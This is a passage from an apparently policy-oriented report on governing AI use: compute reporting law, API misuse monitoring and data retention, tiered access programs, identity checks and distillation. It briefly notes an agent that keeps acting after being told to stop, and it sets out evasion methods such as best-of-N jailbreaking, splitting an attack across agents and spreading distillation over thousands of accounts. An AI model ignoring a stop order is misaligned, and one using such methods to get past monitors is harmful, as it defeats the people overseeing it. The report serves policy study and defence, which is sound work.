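Some customers have made such inspection difficult. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt stored data and keep the keys. They also offer confidential computing, in which the chip processes data in a protected area that even the provider can't read. To inspect a training run protected this way, the provider would have to persuade the customer to turn the protection off or build a secret way around it, which an attacker might later find.

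The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, but only by the government. A company may generally search files on its own service and report what it finds. However, courts may treat the company as the government's agent if it searches mainly to help the government. A federal appeals court found that Google had not acted as a government agent when it searched for images of child sexual abuse. The law required Google to report any such images it found, but didn't require it to look for them.

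On this reasoning, Lu thinks the 2024 proposal would have been fairly safe. It would have required providers to report certain training runs they knew about, but not to search customers' files for more. A law requiring them to examine training data would be much riskier, because cloud firms don't appear to do that for their own purposes. Providers could answer that they have a business reason to look, since their terms of service already forbid malicious uses. That argument would be weaker if they started searching only when the law required it.

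If an automated detector flags a training run and no employee checks it, it is unclear whether the government needs a warrant to examine the customer's data. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about this in cases involving images of child abuse. Two courts found that investigators had gone beyond the company's own search by opening files that no employee had viewed, while two others allowed investigators to open such files without a warrant.

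Customers would also have to show that they could reasonably expect privacy. Lu compares encrypted data to the contents of a locked briefcase, and some lower courts have reasoned similarly. The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagrees, partly because he likens encryption to translating a text into another language, which the Fourth Amendment has not traditionally protected. The Supreme Court has not settled the question. Lu adds that forcing a provider to write decryption software could violate the First Amendment, since it would compel the company to express something in code.

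Coarse records avoid most of these problems. Lu considers it legally safer to require reports of objective facts, such as the amount of processing power used or the length of a training run. American courts often give less protection to information that people have given to a company, and a customer can't reasonably expect to hide from a cloud firm how many chips they rent. Confidential computing doesn't hide this information from the firm, which needs it for billing.

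Physical measurements fall in between. Rahman and Tajdari's readings, taken once per second, don't contain the customer's data. But Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover models' structure and weights. Engineers could reduce this risk by recording less often, or by keeping only the detector's output and deleting the measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp's results suggest that recording less often would not greatly reduce accuracy, which fell only slightly when they used 1/256 as many readings.

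For the largest training runs, a regulator may not need the cloud firm to find out anything more about the work. Once the regulator knows that a company has rented 29,000 chips for 100 days, it can ask the company what it is building and, if the law allows, require it to provide test results. The company might lie, but the regulator would already know its name, the size of its cluster and the dates of the run. Someone using nine chips for a week would leave the same kinds of records, but those records would give the regulator no reason to ask about the work.

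## Monitoring how models are used through APIs

A lab that serves a model through an API can learn much more about its customers' work than a cloud firm can from usage records. But the lab can detect some kinds of misuse only if it keeps the text of requests and replies for weeks, and many customers object to that.

### A design from 2020

*Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (2020), by Javadi, Cloete and colleagues at the University of Cambridge, proposed a way for providers to find out when customers misuse their AI services. At the time, cloud firms mostly sold narrow services such as translation and facial recognition. A customer might send a photograph and get back the location of each face in it, and the provider rarely knew what the customer did with the result.

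The proposed system has two main parts. One collects information about each request, including its time and size, the internet address it came from, the photograph and the result. Providers already record some of this because they bill by the request. The other part checks the information for signs of misuse, which the researchers call "misuse indicators". In facial recognition, a very high rate of requests or a large number of faces in each picture could mean a customer is watching a whole population. Repeated searches for one face could mean someone is tracking a person. Combining services can reveal more. For example, a customer whose pictures contain both crowds and placards may be screening a protest.

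Providers cannot foresee every kind of misuse, so the system also compares each customer's current activity with their past activity and with that of other customers. A shop that suddenly starts analyzing thousands of faces might deserve a closer look. Javadi and colleagues stress that these signs are only a reason to investigate, since a harmless photo-album app could show several of them.

They also found two legal obstacles in Europe. First, a provider that monitors for its own purposes is probably responsible under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, for the personal data it examines. Second, some of that data may belong to specially protected categories, and the provider would probably need explicit consent from the people concerned to process it. But it could hardly identify those people without processing the data first.

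The second obstacle is liability. EU law at the time protected companies that passively stored illegal material for customers without knowing about it. A company that monitored its customers might lose this protection or acquire a duty to act on what it found, so Javadi and colleagues thought some providers might prefer to "play dumb". A law requiring monitoring could remove that incentive. It might also solve the consent problem, because the GDPR allows some data processing that a law requires in the public interest.

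### From a flagged request to a closed account

Labs now monitor their models in much the same way. First, classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, check the customer's request and the model's reply. If a classifier detects instructions for making a nerve agent, for example, the system can refuse the request or cut off the reply.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the documentation of four large providers and found that they give customers different amounts of control over these filters. Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers. OpenAI runs its own checks and also offers a free classifier that customers can run before or after they call a model. AWS sells filters that customers can adjust. Google lets customers choose how strictly it blocks hate speech, harassment, dangerous content and sexual content, but does not let them turn off its filter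 for child sexual abuse material. Like other defaults, an adjustable filter does little to stop a company that wants the harmful output.

Providers then store requests and replies so that automated systems can look for patterns. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, according to Ansari. Google's documentation describes a 90-day standard tier and a 60-day tier for certain advanced models. Anthropic keeps text from its most capable models for at least 30 days.

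A person may then review what the automated systems flag. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that its employees cannot read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation if, for example, an automated system has flagged it. Each access is recorded in a log the reviewers cannot alter.

Checking every flag separately would overwhelm reviewers. In an invented example, a lab receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 belong to attacks. A classifier that catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everything else would produce 900 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones. At two minutes per flag, the lab would need about 420 full-time reviewers, and more than 99% of what they read would be harmless. Grouping the flags by account makes the job easier, because an honest engineer might trigger one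 or two while an attacker triggers dozens.

If the lab decides a customer has broken its rules, it can respond in stages. Anthropic's policy allows it to slow an account down, suspend it or close it. AWS may email a customer to ask about suspicious use, and its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* warns that AWS can suspend customers who break the rules or do not reply.

The labs publish some results of this work. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The total number of bans was higher, because the analysis included only cases with enough detail to study. Anthropic found that attackers were using AI in later and more complex stages of their operations.

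Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include cyberattacks, fraud, state surveillance, influence campaigns, work on conventional weapons, biological misuse and illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output without permission. Anthropic banned the accounts in each case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

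These reports show that monitoring catches some serious misuse, but not what share it catches, because nobody knows how many malicious accounts went unnoticed. A banned attacker may also have opened a new account or moved to another company's model.

### Harm spread over many requests

Some attacks are hard to recognize from any single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. If each version has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who sends 300 has about a 95% chance that at least one will succeed. A provider that logs requests can notice the repetition and block the account after the first 20, rather than having to stop all 300 separately.

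An attacker can also divide a task into steps that look innocent. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organizations in which one AI agent gave parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen login details between sessions. Any one of those agents might have received a request that an ordinary system administrator could have written.

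Someone who steals a hospital's API key can send requests under the hospital's name, and the lab may notice only because the account starts to behave differently. An agent can also cause harm that its user never wanted. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after someone tells it to stop. A monitoring system that no longer has the instruction to stop might not flag the agent's later actions.

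All this monitoring conflicts with zero data retention, an arrangement under which a provider does not store a customer's requests or the model's replies. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but the provider cannot later compare it with others. Even under this arrangement, providers keep some data. For example, Anthropic keeps files uploaded through one of its tools until customers delete them, and OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material because US law requires it to report such material.

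### What changed on Amazon Bedrock

When a lab sells its model through a cloud firm, both companies might see the customer's text. For years, AWS told Amazon Bedrock customers that it neither stored their requests and replies nor shared them with the models' developers (*Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*). It ran the models in accounts that the developers could not enter, and its abuse-detection system gave no human access to the text. A hospital could therefore use Claude through Bedrock without showing Anthropic its patients' letters. But Anthropic could not look for misuse of Claude on Bedrock, and AWS could not search past text for patterns because it had not kept any.

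On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and required 30 days of data retention on every platform that offered them. Securosis, a security research firm, examined the terms on Bedrock and found customers could use the models only if they accepted a setting called "provider_data_share". AWS warned that their data would then "leave AWS's data and security boundary". Anthropic, however, said data from Bedrock stayed in AWS. Securosis suggested both accounts might be true if the text stayed on AWS's machines while Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it there.

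By the fall, AWS had published clearer terms. It stores all requests to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and the replies, for up to 30 days and searches them for abuse. AWS employees may review text that a classifier has flagged, but AWS does not share the stored text with the models' developers. This restored the promise that Anthropic would not receive customers' text, but AWS no longer promises users of these models that it won't store their text or that nobody will read it. For OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock, AWS stores only flagged text.

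These terms protect customers' privacy from the lab, but they also split evidence of misuse between companies. If an attacker used Claude through Anthropic, AWS and Google at the same time, each company might see only part of the pattern. The companies could reduce this problem by sharing alerts or the details of suspicious accounts, much as cloud firms could combine their records of large training runs.

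### Why regulated customers objected

The June policy caused trouble for banks, hospitals and law firms, which have legal duties to protect other people's information. If Anthropic could read text sent through Bedrock, it would become a sub-processor under European law, meaning a company that handles personal data for another supplier. Securosis pointed out that customers would have to amend contracts, update their records and reconsider the legal basis for each use of the model. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that financial, healthcare and legal firms had been unable to adopt the models. The GDPR permits some data retention of this kind, but a company that cannot justify it may have to avoid the model.

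Securosis also worried about the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. The Act already applied to AWS, which is also an American company, but AWS could not hand over conversations it had never stored.

The way AWS introduced the change made things worse. A single command could turn on data sharing for a whole account, and anyone with the right kind of key could send it. Many companies' security tools did not monitor the part of Bedrock that received the command. Companies could block the setting, but Securosis found that AWS had not published instructions for doing so when the models launched.

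Many customers accepted the monitoring. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that they mainly wanted their own employees to review flagged text, because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or reports on the safety of drugs, and those employees already had the necessary training and permission. Companies also wanted to avoid having another firm hold their data, since they would then have to notify all their customers.

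### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had designed with more than 100 customers. When a customer such as a bank sends a request, the text of the exchange goes into cloud storage that the customer rents and encrypts with its own keys. Automated systems then examine a moving window of recent activity for signs of problems such as stolen login details or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons.

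If they find something, they send the bank an alert called a Safety Case, which contains none of the original text. The bank's security staff can look up the conversation and decide what to do. No employee of Anthropic or the cloud firm can read it, according to Pogorelec, and neither company keeps a copy after the text reaches the bank's storage. Anthropic does not charge for the system, but the customer pays for the storage.

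Kovacs (2026) reported on November 24, in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, that EFS had entered public beta, which means customers can use it while its developer is still testing it. EFS works with Anthropic's own platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, and Pogorelec lists Microsoft's service as "coming soon". On Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud firm runs the safeguards, so the text never leaves its systems.

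While customers waited, Anthropic let eligible companies use the Fable models with zero data retention. AWS offers them this on Bedrock for Fable 5 and 5.1 through December 31, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, real-time classifiers still apply and the company may withdraw the arrangement. Even so, Anthropic served some of its largest customers during the fall without the monitoring it had said these models needed. It may have judged that well-known banks were unlikely to attack anyone, though their API keys could still be stolen.

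OpenAI had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, on August 19 and planned to start rolling it out in September. The main difference is what the lab learns. Under OpenAI's design, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the type of activity and its severity, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the account. Anthropic's announcement mentions alerts to the customer but none to its own staff.

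| Arrangement | Where the text is stored | Can automated systems compare requests? | Who learns of an alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day retention for the Fable models | With Anthropic, or with the cloud firm on Bedrock and Google Cloud | Yes | Approved reviewers, who may read the text (AWS's own staff on Bedrock) |
| Zero data retention | Nowhere, with a few exceptions | No | The provider, for single requests |
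| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account | Yes | The customer |
| Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys | Yes | The customer in full; OpenAI gets the type and severity |

### The argument over zero data retention

The best reason not to store conversations is that nobody can steal, leak or demand a record that does not exist. A lab's logs could contain millions of medical letters, contracts and business plans, which would make them valuable to criminals and foreign governments. Encryption and strict rules for reviewers reduce but do not remove the danger. Ansari notes that checking individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and that privacy law has not caught up with the technology.

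Retention rules can reduce safety if they drive customers away. A law firm that cannot accept 30 days of storage might choose a model from a less careful company, or run an open model on its own machines, where no provider monitors its use. The original provider could then no longer check the firm's requests as they arrived, which it could do even under zero data retention.

Anthropic argues that effective detection requires it to compare activity over time and across accounts. This reasoning is sound for repeated jailbreak attempts and stolen API keys, but the company's misuse reports do not show how many of the reported operations it would have missed without stored text.

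The reports also contain little evidence about the models the new policy covers. The Next Web notes that the cases in the September report involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, apart from one case of distillation that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. The lack of other cases means little, because Fable 5 had been available for less than three months when the reporting period ended. Attackers might have found it too expensive or too well protected, or Anthropic might not have noticed them. Anthropic could clarify the matter by testing its single-request classifiers on past attacks and publishing how many they missed.

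EFS removes much of the conflict when the customer is the victim. A bank wants to know if someone has stolen its key, an employee is misusing the model or an agent has broken into an internal database, so it has good reason to investigate. But it also has to find the staff to do so, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

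The system is weaker when the customer is the attacker, because a company using Claude to break into its competitors' computers could ignore the alerts. Anthropic limits this risk by deciding which organizations are eligible. OpenAI's design protects the lab a little more, since even a brief signal that an account appears to be attacking other companies would be enough to start an inquiry. But the lab would then have to judge the customer without seeing the text, and an innocent customer might have to share confidential material to clear its name.

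### Whom monitoring can stop

Ansari assessed 20 ways to govern AI models while they are running. Six monitor use, seven verify claims about it, and seven enforce rules. The 20 methods include usage records, identity checks, output filters, rate limits and account suspension. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already had a commercial product or feature to build on. Two more could be ready in about two to three years, two need longer research, and one is speculative.

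A regulator cannot necessarily rely on a mechanism just because products already in use provide a foundation for it. One of the 15 mechanisms, for example, is reporting the results of tests of a model's abilities, but the existing products do not prevent a dishonest company from leaving out a bad result. Ansari therefore also rated each mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of capability with four roles: the developer who trains a model, the deployer who runs it, the user, and the person who retrains it for another purpose.

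The mechanisms work best against users with few resources. Ansari rated 13 of the 20 adequate against them, but only six against moderately capable users and three against highly capable ones. Three offered partial protection against a highly capable deployer, such as a government that runs a model on its own computers, and the other 17 were inadequate. Most of the mechanisms need the cooperation of whoever runs the model, and a government that owns the machines can delete the logs and switch off the filters. Cryptographic signatures are somewhat more resistant, because the government would have to steal or compromise a company's signing key to forge them.

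Someone with access to a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. If another company runs the retrained model, that company can still screen requests with a separate classifier or suspend the user's account. These safeguards don't work if the person who retrained the model also controls the machines it runs on.

The ratings depend heavily on one researcher's judgment. A second person independently rated the readiness of seven of the 20 mechanisms and agreed with Ansari on five. The second rater scored the other two, signing agents' actions and monitoring models' written reasoning, one step more cautiously. Using those scores would reduce the number of mechanisms with a foundation in production from 15 to 13. Ansari reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 when small disagreements count for less than large ones and 0.53 when all disagreements count equally, where 1 is perfect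 agreement and 0 is no more than chance. Neither figure is precise, because the second person rated only seven mechanisms. The check also covered only readiness, so the conclusion about governments rests mainly on the argument that they can run models themselves.

A lab may know little about how a government uses its model, even when the government has not fully taken it over. During the war on Iran that began in February 2026, the US military used Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir that reportedly ran Claude. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike. Amodei said a human makes the final decision.

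When a contractor builds a model into a military system, the lab may depend on the contractor or the military to tell it what happened. Even a complete log of requests might not have been enough to answer the question about Minab. An officer's request to summarize reports about a building might look the same whether the officer wanted to choose a target, avoid one or update a map. To learn whether the summary contributed to a strike, an investigator would also need the military's records of how it chose the target.

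## Controlling who may use a model

Monitoring starts only after a customer has access to a model, but a lab can also decide beforehand who gets access and what each customer may do with it. Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) gave this way of releasing AI its name. Under structured access, people use a model through an interface that the developer controls, without holding a copy.

### Using a model without holding it

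Shevlane starts from the fact that a model's weights are both information and a tool. People can inspect and copy the weights, and with the right computer they can also use them to write essays or sort documents. A developer who publishes the weights shares both the information and the tool, while one who offers an API shares only the tool.

Sharing only part of the information about a model rarely works as a compromise, because no amount of it allows only good uses. For example, Microsoft researchers published DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, but held back the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was useless without that code, but people who found a replacement online had a complete chatbot.

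An API lets the developer offer different abilities to different customers. When OpenAI began selling access to its language model GPT-3 in 2020, it allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case. The developer can also limit how many requests each customer sends, withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous, and change the rules after release. After releasing Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic revised the filters that catch dangerous biology questions. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the new filters interrupt harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology 85% less often.

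Many of these controls can be applied outside the model. Shevlane points out that a developer that doesn't want its model used for medical diagnosis could vet its customers and turn away anyone who wants to diagnose patients, instead of trying to remove medical text from the training data. Similarly, laboratories that make DNA to order need to screen orders in case a customer wants to build a biological weapon.

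Structured access also has to prevent copying, because a customer who builds a copy of the model can use it without following the provider's rules. An API keeps the weights from customers, but they can still train another model on the replies they receive.

### Identity, location and ownership

Anthropic asks only some customers to prove who they are, for example when they want certain capabilities. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says that an individual needs a physical passport, driver's license or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. An organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. OpenAI has used automated identity checks for individuals in its cybersecurity program since February 2026.

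Identity checks make bans harder to escape, because a banned person needs someone else's documents to regain access. However, these checks can't show what someone plans to do.

Labs also refuse customers because of where they are or who owns them. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and in September 2025 it announced that it would also refuse companies elsewhere if companies from China or other countries it does not serve owned more than half of them. Identifying such customers is harder for a lab than for a data center operator under the November 2026 export rule, because a lab may have many small customers, any of which could be a front for someone else.

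Access to Anthropic's most sensitive models has also depended on nationality. Project Glasswing gave selected organizations early access to a model called Mythos Preview, and before the government's order of June 2026, Anthropic was extending the project to about 150 new organizations in more than fifteen countries. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 later that year, only some US organizations could use it at first, and the company was working with the government to admit others.

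### Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it describes as the same underlying model at the same price (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and anyone with a paid plan or an API account can use it. Customers have to apply for Mythos 5.2.

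When Fable's safeguards flag a question, the user usually gets an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that most of the company's applications send flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Opus 5. API customers have to set up this fallback themselves. Since Fable 5.1, Anthropic has let ordinary users look for software flaws but not write programs that exploit them.

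The safeguards make little difference to most other work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, and attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards activated. An earlier pair differed more on a coding test, where Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%.

*Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) describes Mythos 5.2 as lacking Fable's safeguards. In practice, Anthropic relaxes them to different degrees for different customers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers of access for security work. The second is for "red teams", groups that attack computer systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses.

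| Access | Who may have it | Security work it allows | Maximum users | Target time for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Paying customers, without applying | Finding and fixing flaws in software | No program limit | None needed |
| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming reported flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks |
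| Specialized Access | Organizations | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | No set target |

In its launch announcement, Anthropic invites only organizations to apply for Mythos, but the program's rules allow individuals to apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos 5.2.

The higher tiers require much more evidence. For example, a small testing firm without a recognized accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report or client reference. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. If an organization exceeds its user limit on Anthropic's developer platform, all its teams there lose their special access until it is back within the limit.

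The three tiers also cover recent versions of Opus and Sonnet, Anthropic's less powerful models. This makes sense because much of the dangerous ability is not unique to Mythos. On CVE Rediscovery, a test of finding known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% and Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% with its safeguards off.

A security firm approved to write exploits with Mythos is still subject to the biology safeguards, including restrictions on virus research. Scientists apply to a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government.

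### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI started a similar program slightly earlier. It announced the program in February 2026, in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, along with GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for security work. By April, the company was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

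OpenAI and Anthropic relax their restrictions in different ways. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 further to produce GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests and can analyze compiled software without the source code. Anthropic keeps one model and changes the safeguards around it, so it can move a customer to a different tier without further training. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders on April 30, two weeks after Anthropic launched its own verification program.

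For biology, OpenAI has one program for its main models and another for GPT-Rosalind, its most capable model for biological research. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets the terms for the main models. Only organizations can apply, and their research must fit their mission. They must name someone to watch for misuse by insiders, and they must report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can end access without a refund, and a customer whose violation leads to a lawsuit against OpenAI must cover the damages.

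These terms make the customer another gatekeeper. A university employs the researchers and controls its laboratories, so it may notice a suspicious project whose requests to the model look harmless. It also has a reputation and money to lose. The terms would do much less to restrain a company set up only to get access.

### How well the controls hold

Some of the best figures on evasion come from distillation. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Labs often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude.

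In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts averaged roughly 670 exchanges each, as many as a busy programmer might have in a few weeks. A limit of 1,000 exchanges per account would not have stopped a campaign that spread its requests evenly. Shevlane suggested such limits as a defense against copying, but they work only if the lab can prevent one customer from opening thousands of accounts.

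In September, Anthropic attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese labs. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that one campaign, attributed to Alibaba, involved 151 million exchanges, about nine times as many as the three in February combined. The labs used fraudulent accounts, stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys. They also bought transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers. Closing accounts does not fully prevent these purchases, because the buyer doesn't need an account.

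Anthropic says it disrupted these campaigns, but the labs already had the replies by then. How much they gained is unclear. In the same month, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting abilities from American models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither these accusations nor Anthropic's figures measure how much Chinese AI depends on the practice.

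Anthropic argues that distillation is a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because the copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in saying this because it is losing sales to imitators, but the argument is plausible, since a new developer has to choose to add safeguards and may not do so. However, a copied model learns mainly from the original's answers, so if Fable routes questions about exploits to an older model, a distiller gets fewer of Fable's best answers on that subject. Skills such as general coding are harder to protect this way, because paying customers want them and attackers can use them too.

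With Fable 5.1, Anthropic made its model somewhat harder to copy by blocking a publicly known technique for extracting the model's reasoning. The change at first applied only to new API accounts, to avoid breaking existing customers' software, but Anthropic planned to extend it to everyone with later models.

The distillation figures are weak evidence of how well identity checks work, because most accounts probably never had to pass one. There seem to be no public figures on how many people have passed the checks with false documents.

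Stolen API keys are especially dangerous in the vetted programs, because the thief also gets the customer's permissions. Anthropic therefore requires organizations with Defense Access to replace their keys at least every seven days. If a key is equally likely to be stolen at any point in that week, and nobody notices, the thief can use it for an average of three and a half days. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. On Anthropic's own developer platform, the two higher tiers already require customers to turn off API keys and sign in by other means.

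An approved security firm could also defeat the vetting by reselling its access to clients whom Anthropic would have rejected. Under the program's rules, a firm needs separate approval for each service in which it uses its access for clients. In an approved service, the firm's own staff use Claude, and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let clients send their own requests to the model. A dishonest firm could ignore these rules, and Anthropic would then have to notice from the firm's requests that someone else was writing them.

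### The burden on honest users

Critics say these controls mostly inconvenience people who would do no harm. Soon after its release, Anthropic's Fable 5 met a backlash from AI researchers because it sent some questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an older model, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its ordinary safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" doing beneficial work.

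Identity checks create a risk of fraud even for people who pass them. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* notes that the data may include a picture of the person's identity document, its number and their date of birth. Unlike a stolen password, which is easy to change, a stolen passport scan and selfie can be useful to a fraudster for years. Anthropic says it does not train models on this data or copy the images to its own systems. Persona holds the images, so customers have to trust both companies.

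Better filters can reduce the number of people who need to apply. Anthropic has changed its biology filters, and it estimates that programmers using Fable 5.1 in its coding tool see about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards than they did with Fable 5. Approval can also be quick. AppSec Santa describes a security researcher whose work Claude blocked in the morning and whose application Anthropic approved that afternoon. That is only one case, and someone who already works in security can more easily prove that they do security work than a student can.

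These requirements are hardest on people outside established organizations. An independent researcher can get Defense Access but can't apply for Red Team Access, however skilled they are. A new testing firm may have to wait until its registration is a year old. Even established firms have been waiting longer than the two-week target for Red Team Access because of high demand. While applicants wait, Anthropic gives them a lower tier if they qualify for it. Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days.

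These restrictions are easier to justify for exploits than for ordinary security work. A person who finds a flaw can usually report it without building a working attack, so Defense Access covers much of what an independent researcher needs. But software companies sometimes dismiss a report until someone shows that the flaw is dangerous, and a researcher who can't use the model for exploits has to write that demonstration without its help.

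Researchers who study the models themselves may want to examine a model's internal workings to learn why it deceives people or how its safeguards fail, but an ordinary API doesn't give them access to the weights. Anthropic's security program doesn't either, since it only adjusts the model's cybersecurity safeguards.

Shevlane proposed two ways to give outside researchers this kind of access without releasing a model. A researcher could send the lab a program that analyzes the weights, and the lab could run it and return the results. Or the lab could give trusted researchers deeper access if they agreed not to share anything that would help others rebuild the model. Governments could require labs to provide a minimum level of access, so that a lab could not refuse researchers who might embarrass it. Shevlane also suggested a shared organization that would host models from many developers and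 employ experts to decide who could use which abilities. This would help universities and small labs that can't afford to run their own secure service.

### How much time the controls buy

In cybersecurity, access controls can prevent harm permanently even if they only delay attackers' access to a capable model, because a flaw fixed in the meantime is no use to an attacker who gets a better model later. The objection that these controls only delay misuse is still partly right, since attackers can wait if anyone will soon be able to download a model as good as Mythos 5.2.

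Suppose that defenders with early access to a model fix 10% of the remaining flaws in a set of programs every month. They will have fixed 27% of the original flaws after three months and 72% after a year. These numbers are invented, and new software brings new flaws, but the example shows that the value of delaying wider access depends on how fast defenders work as well as on how long the delay lasts.

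Anthropic restricted early access partly to help defenders. In April 2026, it gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organizations for defensive work through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that Mythos 5 was available in Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs. More companies can therefore benefit from the model without being able to ask it for an attack. Anthropic also launched a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software, whose maintainers often have little money for security.

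The delay also gave Anthropic time to work on safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* conceded that neither the company nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had strong enough safeguards to release a model with such abilities to everyone. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic released Fable 5 less than three months after the restricted preview. So most customers got the rest of the model fairly quickly, while the strongest abilities stayed restricted.

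Restricting access to a model gives defenders time to prepare before attackers get a similar one, but strict vetting can keep some defenders from using that time. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains important software may not know that the verification programs exist, or may lack the staff to apply. Organizations in countries that Anthropic does not serve can't apply at all. When a similar model becomes freely available, attackers can use it against all of them, even if they have had no chance to prepare. So there is a good case for admitting people quickly for defensive work, accepting that some will be dishonest, and admitting far fewer to the tiers for exploits and critical systems.

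Distillation shortens the delay. If rivals can copy a useful part of a model's abilities within months, defenders have less time to use their lead, and a lab that wants to protect that lead has to secure its ordinary accounts as well as its vetted programs.

Delaying wider access to a model probably helps less in biology than in software security, because biology has no equivalent of a software update that quickly protects everyone. Early access may help scientists design a vaccine or a better test for a disease, but they still have to run trials, manufacture the product and persuade people to use it. A head start of a year, which might be enough to repair much of the world's important software, could therefore be too short to prepare for a new virus.

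## What open release removes and what it leaves

Access controls give defenders a head start, which ends when someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. A developer that publishes weights can no longer watch for misuse, strengthen its safeguards, choose its users or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The loss is permanent because nobody can recall the copies.

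Many people use open models through a service, though, and the firm that runs the service (the host) gains some of the powers the developer gave up. The maintainers of an open framework never had most of these powers.

| Intervention | Open framework code | Open weights run by a host | Open weights run by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | None | The host can monitor, but the developer can't | None, apart from a cloud firm's usage records |
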